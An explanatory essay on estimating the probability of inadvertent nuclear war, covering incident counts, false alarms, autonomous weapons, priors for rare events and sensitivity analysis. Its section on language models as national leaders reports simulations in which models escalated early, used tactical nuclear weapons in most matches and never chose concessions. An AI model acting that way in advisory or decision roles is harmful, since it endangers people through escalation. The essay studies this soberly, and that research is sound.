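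Global Zero, a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, counted 871 military incidents between Russian and US or NATO forces from 2014 to 2019, about 145 a year (*New Evidence Highlights Risk of Nuclear Conflict Between NATO and Russia*). Such incidents seldom reach the level of a dispute. *Findings* (Foley 2021), the project's report on those years, defines an incident as a publicly known interaction that carries a significant risk of escalation or of serious diplomatic damage. About 70% were air incidents, and many of these were routine interceptions.

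The definition already includes a judgement about danger, but the project's ratings suggest that most of the events it tracked were not very dangerous. According to Quartz's *A worrisome number of the world's military conflicts involve countries with nuclear capabilities*, an early Global Zero analysis classed only three of 78 military events in east Asia as high-risk. If the same share applied to Russia and NATO, five or six of their 145 incidents a year would be high-risk. Foley reports that the team later tried to score each incident for risk but struggled to rate them consistently.

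The number of incidents doesn't always reflect the state of relations. Foley found that it stayed steady from 2017 to 2019 even as relations between Russia and NATO deteriorated. She attributes the earlier rise mainly to air incidents, which depend on policy. A government that orders more patrols will have more encounters, whether or not either side has become more likely to shoot.

False alarms in missile-warning systems are another possible unit to count. When an American sensor gave a warning, officers automatically held a missile display conference to check it. If the threat still looked real, they held a threat assessment conference. The next step was a missile attack conference, which brought in the president. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year for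 1977–1983, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. There is no known case of an American missile attack conference.

| Counting unit | Place and period | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Major crisis over Cuba | US and Soviet Union or Russia, 1960–2010 | 0.02 |
| Threat assessment conference | US, 1977–1983 | 0 or 2 |
| International crisis | Worldwide, 1918–2021 | 4.9 |
| Militarized dispute | Worldwide, 1816–1992 | More than 11 |
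| Military incident | US or NATO and Russia, 2014–2019 | 145 |
| Missile display conference | US, 1977–1983 | 43–255 |

Missile display conferences were between 2,000 and 13,000 times as frequent as major crises over Cuba. An estimate can start from either rate, but the probability of the next step in the chain depends on which one is used. It is tiny for conferences, since nearly all of them ended within minutes, and large for a Cuba-type crisis.

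The rate of a rare event is also hard to estimate precisely. If crises occur independently and at a constant rate, observing one in fifty years gives a 95% confidence interval from one every 2,000 years to one every nine years. For the 512 ICB crises, the same calculation gives an interval of about 9% on either side of the observed rate. An analyst can estimate the rate of a more common event more precisely, but must then rely on judgement for more of the path from that event to catastrophe.

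### A collection of sixty nuclear incidents

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and provides 14 scenarios for classifying them. In six scenarios, a government starts a nuclear war knowing that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has happened or is under way, and responds with nuclear weapons. The incidents include wars, crises, accidents with bombs, terrorist attempts to obtain nuclear material, and 15 false alarms.

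The collection is good evidence that certain things can happen. In 1960 a new American radar reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack, and in 1966 a short circuit in a display caused a French bomber to take off with a nuclear weapon on board. The collection can also provide minimum counts. An analyst counting confrontations between two nuclear-armed states could, on a strict reading, include six: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, the Sino-Soviet border in 1969, the American alert during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002. That is about one every twelve years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. A looser reading that adds India and Pakistan in 1990, the Ukraine crisis of 2013–2015 and the exchange of threats between the United States and North Korea gives about one every eight years.

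The collection can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. Three of its entries are alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1983. In those seven years American officers held at least 513 missile display conferences (255 in the busiest year and at least 43 in each of the others), so the collection contains fewer than 1% of the alarms that led to such a conference. Baum and colleagues say it is probably incomplete. They searched some scenarios more thoroughly than others, and they expect they found a larger share of the incidents involving the United States, which is relatively open about them.

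The collection's categories and dates also need checking before anyone calculates rates by type or by year. Baum and colleagues found no near-accidental detonation on foreign soil, yet four American hydrogen bombs fell on and around Palomares, Spain, after a mid-air collision in 1966. Their collection lists the 1968 bomber crash at Thule, Greenland, under "home soil", and dates the Israeli attack on the USS Liberty to 1968 instead of June 1967. A chapter by Bennett on the risks of nuclear weapons use lists thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorized detonation, while Baum and colleagues have seven entries under those headings, four of which concern terrorists or a coup.

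Baum and colleagues did not rate how close each incident came to nuclear war, because historians disagree. In some accounts, the second captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 vetoed the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, but the submarine's communications officer later said that the crew never came close to an intentional launch. The 60 incidents therefore can't be used to calculate an escalation probability, and Baum and colleagues do not estimate the chance of nuclear war. They say that Hellman should arguably have used ranges for his rate of initiating events and the share that became crises, because he had only three cases.

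### Incidents with autonomous and uncrewed weapons

None of the 60 incidents involves a weapon that chose its own target. There are more relevant cases elsewhere, but most involve less autonomy than they seem to. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The computer classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the crew accepted this and fired. The loss of the Navy jet was closer to an autonomous engagement. According to Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode, and its missiles launched once the crew had made the launchers ready. Both were attacks on friendly aircraft, so they are evidence about how often such systems make mistakes, but not about how often rival states clash.

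In May 2025, India and Pakistan sent many drones at each other during four days of fighting. Indian officials said Pakistan launched 300 to 400 in a single night, and Pakistan claimed it brought down dozens of Israeli-made Harops. This could count as one crisis, four days with incidents or several hundred incidents, depending on the unit. A Harop can home in on radar signals by itself or attack a target that an operator picks from its video. Public accounts do not establish which method India used, so the Harop attacks may have been autonomous, but nobody can confidently count them as such.

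Most Russian drone incursions into NATO airspace count as uncrewed incidents but not as autonomous ones. In September 2025, about twenty drones crossed into Poland in one night, and allied aircraft shot some of them down. This was an incident because governments disagreed about whether it was deliberate. But drones of this kind normally fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch and do not select targets, and pilots fired the shots in reply.

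None of these cases is a confirmed attack by one state's autonomous weapon on a rival's forces without human approval. Many such attacks may have happened in Ukraine, where both armies use drones that can guide themselves in the last part of an attack. But an unapproved strike between armies already at war does not start a war, so it does not belong in a chain that estimates the probability of new wars. The wiki's figure of 25 incidents a year would be low for close encounters between Russia and NATO alone, but nothing in this record supports it for unapproved autonomous attacks between states at peace.

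### Turning crises into incidents per year

To give crises and calm periods separate incident rates, an analyst needs to know how much of an average year is crisis time. Let c be the number of crises per year and d their average length in days. The expected number of crisis days per year is then c × d. If incidents occur at a rate of r₁ per day in a crisis and r₀ per day in calm periods, the total is

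incidents per year = (c × d × r₁) + (365 − c × d) × r₀.

For example, Barrett and colleagues note that in a crisis American officers would have treated an unresolved missile display conference as a sign of attack, whereas in calm times they required confirmation from another type of sensor. Barrett and colleagues also ran a version of their model in which only alarms during a crisis can lead to war. Under that assumption, the analyst needs only the first half of the formula.

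Suppose a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occurs once in fifty years (c = 0.02) and lasts 30 days, the length of time American forces were on heightened alert in 1962. An average year then has 0.6 crisis days. At 43 to 255 conferences a year, there are 0.12 to 0.70 a day, so a crisis would include between 3.5 and 21 of them. The long-run average is 0.07 to 0.42 a year, about 600 times fewer than the raw count. Counting only the 13 days from when President Kennedy's advisers learned of the missiles to the agreement with Moscow lowers the range to 0.03 to 0.18 a year.

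This calculation assumes that alarms are equally common in crises and in calm. Baum and colleagues think this is roughly true of alarms with nonmilitary causes, such as a moonrise or a weather rocket, but they expect military exercises to cause more alarms when tensions are high. Their collection contains five incidents from the 30 days of alert in 1962, including a bear that set off an intruder alarm and a satellite that radar operators mistook for a missile. Historians have studied those weeks unusually closely, so part of the apparent cluster may come from better records.

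The analyst has to count incidents over the same period used as the length of the crisis. Four of the five incidents fell within the 13 days. Dividing four by 13 and then multiplying by 30 days of alert would give more than nine incidents per crisis, although only five are on record. For other crises, *Introducing the ICBe Dataset* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2022) offers a better starting point, because it breaks the ICB's written accounts of crises into individual events. An analyst could count the armed encounters in each crisis and divide by the length of that crisis.

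The yearly average can also mislead when it is used in the next step, because these alarms occur only in crises, which come once in fifty years. A crisis year may have twenty alarms, but nearly all other years have none, so the chance of at least one alarm in any year is about 2%. Treating the alarms as independent events with an average of 0.42 a year would put that chance at 34% (1 − e^(−0.42)). The analyst should therefore calculate the chance of catastrophe for a whole crisis, then multiply it by the number of crises per year.

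### Secrecy, under-reporting and changing deployment

All of these counts miss events, more in some countries than in others. Barrett and colleagues had seven years of American conference numbers but only two comparable Soviet or Russian events, the false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Secrecy is a far more likely explanation for that difference than better Soviet equipment. Even in an open country, news can arrive late. Global Zero's *The Military Incidents Project* describes a Russian fighter exercise over the Danish island of Bornholm in June 2014, during a large political gathering there. The public learned of it only later, from a Danish intelligence report.

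Better reporting can also make incidents seem to be growing more common. Foley's team had more sources each year, as satellite pictures became cheaper and more people posted about military flights on social media, and she warns that this may have raised the totals. One remedy is to count only events that the oldest sources would have recorded.

Comparing two separately compiled lists can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. If one team finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's incidents. If its 30 incidents are also half of all incidents, the true total is about 60, and the two teams together have found 50 of them. Biologists use this method to count animals. If both teams read the same newspapers, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. The method also cannot count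 incidents that both governments keep secret.

Deployment affects the rate even if the weapons do not change. The number of missile display conferences varied sixfold within seven years in a single country. Because the number of autonomous weapons is growing, a rate per flight hour is more useful than a rate per year. Suppose a navy's armed drones have flown 50,000 hours without an unapproved attack. A common rule of thumb for events that have never happened sets the upper 95% limit on the rate at three divided by the number of trials, or one attack per 16,700 hours here. If the fleet flies 200,000 hours next year, its record is still compatible with a rate of up to twelve unapproved attacks that year. This limit holds only if the drones fly in similar conditions. Tests in a navy's own quiet waters provide little evidence of how its drones would behave near a rival's ships.

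## Estimating the chance that an incident escalates

The rate of incidents covers only the first step in a crisis chain. Each later step needs a conditional probability, such as the chance that a navy strikes back once it believes a drone attacked one of its ships on purpose. There are some historical cases for the early steps but none for the last, the use of a nuclear weapon in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Analysts fill the gaps with wargames, simulations in which AI language models play national leaders, and probabilities that experts supply in workshops. These sources apply to different steps, and most of the estimates they produce need correcting before analysts can multiply them together.

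### Steps that have never gone wrong

Suppose rival states have been through n crises, none of which led to the use of a nuclear weapon. The observed frequency of escalation is zero, but using zero for that step would make the probability of the whole chain zero. Analysts usually start instead with a prior, which describes how plausible they consider each value of the escalation probability p before looking at the record. They then shift weight towards the values that fit the record best.

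The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every p between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible. If the crises are independent, all n pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, and this expression gives the new weight of each p. The chance that the next crisis escalates is the average of p under those weights,

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The integral on the right equals 1/(n + 1). Writing p as 1 − (1 − p) turns the one on the left into 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2), which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The division leaves

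P(next crisis escalates) = 1/(n + 2).

After five safe crises the estimate is 1/7, or 14%, and after fifty it is 1/52, or 1.9%. Both are averages over a wide range of possible values. After five safe crises, there is still a 5% chance that p is above 39%, and after fifty, a 5% chance that it is above 5.7%.

The formula gives the same answer as adding two imaginary crises to the record, one that escalated and one that did not. As long as no real crisis escalates, the imaginary escalation is the only one in the calculation, however long the record grows. An analyst who thinks it absurd to start from an even chance of nuclear use can lower the estimate by adding more imaginary crises that did not escalate.

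| Imaginary crises added | Estimate with no record | After 5 safe crises | After 50 safe crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 escalated, 1 peaceful (uniform prior) | 50% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 1 escalated, 9 peaceful | 10% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 escalated, 99 peaceful | 1% | 0.95% | 0.67% |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of 15 with five real crises, and still by a factor of nearly three with fifty. No prior in the table is neutral. An even chance, for example, is a reasonable starting point for the step from a missile strike to a counterstrike, but a poor one for the step from a lost drone to nuclear war.

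On a strict reading of the collection by Baum and colleagues, nuclear-armed states have confronted each other six times without using a nuclear weapon. The uniform prior gives a 1/8 (12.5%) chance that the next confrontation leads to nuclear use. The looser reading, with nine cases, gives 9%. Both estimates are close to the bottom of Hellman's range of 10–50% for the step from a major crisis to nuclear use.

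Multiplying the chance of escalation by the rate of confrontations gives an annual probability of 1.0% on the strict reading (one confrontation every twelve years) and 1.1% on the looser one (one every eight). The two results are close because the number of crises nearly cancels out. With n crises in T years, the product is n/T × 1/(n + 2), which is always below 1/T. Adding hundreds of milder crises would only move the answer towards that ceiling, which is about 1.4% for a record of 70 years. Under the prior in the table's bottom row, the strict reading gives 0.08%. An estimate of "about 1% a year" derived this way therefore mostly reflects the length of the record and the choice of prior.

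A record without failures may also reflect survivorship bias. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that no great-power crisis in the 80 years since 1945 has led to nuclear use, and that this could be because people can observe only the crises that ended without it. This objection is strongest for full-scale nuclear war, which might leave few people to record it. Many people would have survived a single nuclear strike on a fleet, so the record is still some evidence about the chance of first use.

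There is no confirmed case of an unapproved attack by an autonomous weapon between states at peace, so n is zero. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of escalation therefore stays at the prior mean of 50%. Analysts can use crises between crewed forces in place of the missing cases only if they also estimate how autonomy changes the odds of escalation. There is some experimental evidence on that effect.

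### Wargames with people

In a wargame, people play through an invented crisis and the organiser records what they decide. If the organiser runs the same crisis twice and changes one detail, the difference in decisions shows the effect of that detail, at least on those players. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used this design in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He placed national security professionals in crises where an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, then checked the results with a survey experiment.

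The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, a Boston University account of Lin-Greenberg's work, reports that in wargames with senior officers, every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, while no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes. Lin-Greenberg's explanation is that leaders treat the loss of a machine differently from the loss of a person. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" because a state can shoot one down without forcing the owner into a wider fight.

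The zero-failure formula applies here too, so "none" and "all" should not enter a chain as 0% and 100%. If four teams had played each version, the uniform prior would give a 17% chance of retaliation after the loss of a drone and 83% after the loss of a crewed aircraft, so using a drone instead of a crewed aircraft would cut the chance to a fifth. With ten teams per version, the figures would be 8% and 92%, a cut to an eleventh.

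A real case supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that the likely deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew did restrain him, but only after he had come much closer to a strike than any of the wargame teams that lost a drone.

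*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) argues that drones lower the cost of military operations and so make conflict more frequent, while making each operation less likely to grow into a larger war. An analyst who accounts for the lower chance of escalation per operation but not the more frequent conflict will understate the annual risk.

The finding also applies to fewer kinds of incident than it seems to. Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, so a person was responsible for each flight, and the opponent knew it. More importantly, the side deciding whether to retaliate had lost a drone. In a chain that begins when an autonomous drone attacks a crewed patrol boat, the government making that decision has lost sailors, and evidence about lost machines gives no reason to expect restraint from it. The Longterm Wiki uses a 75% chance of retaliation for every incident, which is near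 the estimate for a lost crewed aircraft in the four-team example but several times too high for a lost drone.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation study that looked at autonomous systems more directly, concluded that decisions made by machines can cause inadvertent escalation, partly because of their speed and partly because machines do not interpret events as people do. This finding justifies including such a step in the chain, but it does not provide a probability. The study recommends wargaming more scenarios and evaluating the escalatory potential of new weapons. It also suggests studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Those cases can help estimate the chance of the first step, the mistaken attack, but they are of little use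 for estimating the chance of retaliation, because allies do not retaliate.

### Language models as national leaders

Wargames are cheaper to run with language models than with people. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the roles of military and foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated states. Their options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and a simulated world responded to each choice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

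Later writers sometimes credit this study with another experiment's result. SIPRI, for example, cites it as showing that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants. Payne attributes that finding to an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) do the same in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and add that the simulation had no nuclear options. Its results therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance of escalation to nuclear use.

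Payne's own tournament used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers over 21 matches and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see. Nuclear threats start at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850, while all-out nuclear war scores 1,000.

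At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the matches. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in matches with a deadline. Nine matches were open-ended, with a cap of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario. GPT-5.2's median peak score per match was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended matches and in all of its matches with a deadline. Claude's median was around 850 in both conditions, so the tournament does not show that deadlines generally cause escalation.

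Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the matches with deadlines also had different stories. Playing the same crisis with and without a deadline would isolate its effect better, but would still provide little evidence about the effect of autonomous weapons' speed. Payne's models went through the same stages of reflection in every turn, whether or not a deadline was near. The deadline changed the incentive, since a losing side knew that its losses would soon become final. This resembles an ultimatum more than an exchange of fire that ends before an officer can react.

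Jensen and colleagues asked eight models separate questions instead of running a continuous game. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each model answered every version of every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8–23% of these answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using it in less than 2% of answers.

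The models often answered the same question differently when asked again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use at least once but not every time. Answers also varied with the country in the decision-maker's role. Across the models, the share of nuclear answers averaged 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know how much, because they have no correct answers or human answers to compare with.

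### Why a simulated frequency is not a probability

A percentage from one of these studies is not a reliable estimate of the probability of a step in the chain, because the same model can produce very different rates in different experiments. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both of the recent experiments, used nuclear weapons in every match with a deadline but recommended their use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because a match contains many decisions. But at 2% per decision, the eleven turns of an average deadline match would lead to nuclear use in only 20% of matches. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up of the matches, which included an opponent that keeps escalating, a losing position and a longer menu of actions.

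Simulation designers also decide how often accidents happen. In Payne's simulation, a rule sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew. Models reached the top of the scale three times in 21 matches. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower action, 950 in one and 725 in the other, and the accident rule raised it to 1,000. Only Gemini chose a full nuclear exchange deliberately. The count of three strategic wars therefore depends partly on the accident rate Payne set.

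The choice of scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose that severe crises escalate 60% of the time and mild ones 2%. If a designer makes half the games severe to keep them interesting, 31% of the games will escalate. If only one real crisis in twenty is severe, the true average is 4.9%. An analyst can correct for this by taking the escalation rate for each type of crisis from the games and the mix of types from the historical record. The correction works only if players behave as leaders would in a real crisis. They may not, because nobody dies when a wargame team gives the wrong order. Payne suggests that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that language models may lack anything comparable.

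The benchmark's roughly 380,000 responses describe the eight models precisely, but its escalation results rest on 76 scenarios. Running those scenarios more times would not show how a government behaves.

Language models in a leader's role also differ from autonomous weapons. An armed drone selects targets and fires, but it can't threaten a nuclear strike or make a concession. The simulated leaders made decisions that belong to presidents and generals. Evidence about them is therefore relevant, if at all, to the steps where officials use AI advice to interpret an attack and choose a reply. An estimate for those steps must also include the chance that officials follow the advice. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 20% of crises and leaders followed 10% of those recommendations, its advice would lead to a threat in 2% of crises.

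Comparisons within a single wargame experiment are more useful than its raw percentages, because many distortions affect both versions of the scenario equally. For example, an experiment might find that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The analyst can take the baseline rate of retaliation from history and, with some caution, apply the experiment's ratio to it.

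### Whether autonomy raises or lowers the chance

Specialists disagree about whether autonomy makes escalation more or less likely, and by how much. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. He writes mainly about AI in and around nuclear forces, but several of the arguments apply to armed drones.

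Those who expect autonomous weapons to cause more escalation point first to their speed, which leaves officers too little time to stop an exchange. Horowitz adds that, even before any fighting starts, a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may adopt a policy of launching its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorize local commanders to fire them. Either choice makes every later incident more dangerous, including those that involve no autonomous weapons.

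The other main argument on this side is automation bias. In laboratory experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In a crisis chain, an officer's check of an alarm is therefore a weaker safeguard when the alarm comes from a machine that is usually right.

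According to SIPRI, AI may predict well when physical laws govern the outcome, such as where a missile will land, but badly when it has to infer intentions from actions. This matters at the step where one side interprets the other's attack. If a system has an excellent record of tracking missiles, an officer may trust it too much when judging whether a launch was deliberate.

Autonomous weapons could also make escalation less likely. If a clash destroys only machines, leaders face less pressure for revenge, as in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. Horowitz argues that faster recognition of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think, and that machines could replace some decisions by tired, angry or poorly trained people. But leaders lose some of that time if missiles also get faster. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and the defenders need three to confirm the launch, so leaders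 have seven minutes to decide. Cutting confirmation to one minute gives them nine. If the attacker then builds a missile that arrives in six minutes, they have only five.

Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would be as careless as pessimists assume. Militaries want their weapons to work and test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether to escalate. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't cover the start of a crisis, when a drone may fire on a patrol boat without human approval.

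The protection a human decision offers also depends on who makes it. In France, Russia and the United States, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a group decision. SIPRI suggests that several layers of human authorisation could catch both technical failures and the biases that AI advice introduces. These layers help less if everyone involved relies on the same machine-generated account of events.

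Both sides could be right at different times. Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first, users trust it too much, and automation bias is at its worst. After some accidents, they trust it too little and may ignore a correct warning. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. He also expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to take more risks with automation, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as candidates. His account is theoretical and includes no numbers, but it is a reason to use different values for different countries and for early and late years.

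The evidence is better for some steps than for others. Experiments with people provide evidence of both automation bias and restraint after the loss of a drone. The most feared mechanism, in which two autonomous forces drive each other into a battle nobody ordered, is supported by argument and wargaming but has no confirmed case.

### Entering the effect as a multiplier

A multiplier, m, lets the analyst account for autonomy without assuming whether it makes escalation more or less likely. If a step has probability p when crewed forces are involved, its probability with autonomous weapons is m × p. An m of 1 means that autonomy makes no difference, 2 means that it doubles the chance, and 0.5 means that it halves it. The baseline p has to come from crises between crewed forces. If it comes from recent years, when drones were already common, it includes part of autonomy's effect, and the multiplier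 counts that part twice.

When p is large, m × p can exceed 1. For example, raising the wiki's 75% chance of retaliation by half would give 112.5%. Multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by m instead avoids this problem. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, and raising those odds by half gives 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance.

Each step should have its own multiplier for autonomy, because the arguments about autonomy's effects concern different steps. In a hypothetical case, autonomy doubles the number of incidents, since leaders use machines more freely, and makes the other side somewhat more likely to see an attack as deliberate. In the same case, its effect on retaliation depends on whether anyone has died, and it makes a fight harder to stop once retaliation has begun.

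| Step | Crewed forces | Autonomous, only machines lost | Autonomous, people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 2 | 4 (m = 2) | 4 (m = 2) |
| Other side believes it was deliberate | 50% | 60% (m = 1.2) | 60% (m = 1.2) |
| Retaliation | 40% | 8% (m = 0.2) | 40% (m = 1) |
| Catastrophe after retaliation | 0.5% | 0.75% (m = 1.5) | 0.75% (m = 1.5) |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.0072 |

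If incidents destroy only machines, autonomy lowers the annual danger by 28% compared with crewed forces, even though three of the four multipliers are above 1. If every incident kills people, the danger is 3.6 times as high as with crewed forces. Autonomy stops lowering the danger once about one incident in ten kills someone. It is therefore more useful to estimate the share of incidents with deaths than to refine the retaliation rate further. Observers can also measure this share by counting incidents, which they can't do for most numbers in the chain.

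Setting m to 1 usually biases the estimate when the direction of an effect is unknown. Suppose an analyst thinks autonomy is equally likely to halve or double the chance of catastrophe. The average multiplier is then (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, because doubling adds more than halving subtracts. A baseline of 1% a year becomes 1.25%, and the analyst should also report that the answer is either 0.5% or 2%, depending on which side of the dispute is right.

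## Measuring how far the assumed ranges move the result

No one knows the exact probability of each step in a crisis chain, such as a navy striking back, so the analyst chooses each value from a defensible range. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies these values and records how far the result moves. This explores parameter uncertainty, or uncertainty about the numbers in the model. The analyst has to build a different model to explore structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model has the right steps and connections.

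### Changing one input at a time

The Longterm Wiki gives a range for each of the four steps in its chain. The earlier recalculation used the midpoints, which multiply to a 19.5% chance of catastrophe per incident. The simplest sensitivity test sets one step to the low end of its range and then the high end, while keeping the other three at their midpoints.

| Step | Range | Chance per incident at the low end | Chance per incident at the high end |
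|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 30–70% | 11.7% | 27.3% |
| Retaliation | 60–90% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| Counterstrike | 70–90% | 17.1% | 21.9% |
| Spiral | 50–80% | 15.0% | 24.0% |

The misinterpretation factor moves the result most because its range is the widest relative to its value. The formula multiplies the factors together, so a 10% increase in any one of them raises the result by 10%. The table therefore shows where better evidence would narrow the estimate most, which may not be where a government could reduce the danger most.

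Changing one input at a time also doesn't show the effect of being wrong about several at once. With all four steps at their low ends, the chance per incident is 6.3% (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). With all four at their high ends, it is 45.4%. These are the lowest and highest values the ranges allow, and each requires four errors in the same direction.

### Drawing all the inputs at once

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely different combinations of input values are. The computer draws a value for each input from its assumed range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst usually reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results, which contains 90% of them.

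If every value within a range is equally likely and the four inputs are drawn independently, the wiki's chain gives a 90% range of about 11–30% per incident, with a median of 19%. This is much narrower than 6.3–45.4% because low draws for some steps usually offset high draws for others. The chance that all four inputs land in the top tenth of their ranges is one in 10,000.

The narrowing depends on drawing each input independently. If two governments distrust each other more than the analyst assumed, misinterpretation, retaliation and counterstrike all become more likely. In the extreme case, where all four inputs always sit at the same point in their ranges, the 90% range widens to 7–42%. The average also rises, from 19.5% to 21.6%, because high values now multiply other high values. An analyst who samples independently is therefore assuming that a high value for one input doesn't make high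 values for the others more likely, even if the analysis never states this.

### When a missing step matters more than the ranges

Neither method can reproduce the wiki's annual figure of 4.2% for 25 incidents a year. If the incidents are independent, setting all four steps to their lowest values still gives an annual probability of 80%. The earlier recalculation showed that the wiki's figure requires a missing factor of about 0.9%. Simulating the four printed steps would not reveal that factor.

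| What varies | Lowest annual probability | Highest annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four ranges, without a missing factor | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| All four ranges, with the missing factor fixed at 0.9% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| The missing factor, from 0.1% to 5%, with the four steps at their midpoints | 0.5% | 22% |

Once the missing factor is included, moving all four steps from one end of their ranges to the other changes the annual probability about sevenfold. Moving the missing factor alone from 0.1% to 5% changes it about 45-fold. If an analyst added the factor to the simulation as a fifth input, with equal weight on every doubling between those limits, it would account for about 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk per incident. Structural uncertainty is therefore much larger than parameter uncertainty in this model.

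Adding the missing factor turns doubt about the model's structure into a parameter with a range. Analysts can do this only for omissions they have noticed, so a model can produce a narrow interval around a badly wrong answer.

### A Monte Carlo model of inadvertent nuclear war

The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues is a complete example of the method. It estimates the annual probability that the United States or Russia launches nuclear missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Its three levels of false alarm are the missile display, threat assessment and missile attack conferences described earlier.

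The model is a fault tree with an OR gate at the top, joining launches during calm periods and launches during a crisis. In each branch, an AND gate requires three events: a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, the alarm's escalation to a missile attack conference, and a decision to launch. Through another OR gate, the crisis branch also includes display conferences that officers have not resolved by the time leaders must decide. A terrorist nuclear explosion that resembles a missile strike can enter either branch.

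To calculate the rate of mistaken launches from the tree, Barrett and colleagues treat each kind of alarm as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms occur independently at a constant average rate. They add rates joined by OR and, at each AND, multiply the rate by a conditional probability. In an invented example, two sources produce 1 and 0.5 serious alarms a year, 2% of the alarms reach the leaders, and leaders launch in 10% of those cases. The rate of mistaken launches is (1 + 0.5) × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.003 a year. The probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is therefore 1 − e^(−0.003), or about 0.3%.

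In the model, the time available to decide affects how many alarms remain unresolved. If officers need y minutes on average to explain an alarm, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes, 1% of alarms remain unexplained if officers have 16 minutes to decide, 42% if they have three, and all of them if they have none. The same formula would suit a drone clash in which an officer has to find out whether the first shot was a mistake before nearby units return fire.

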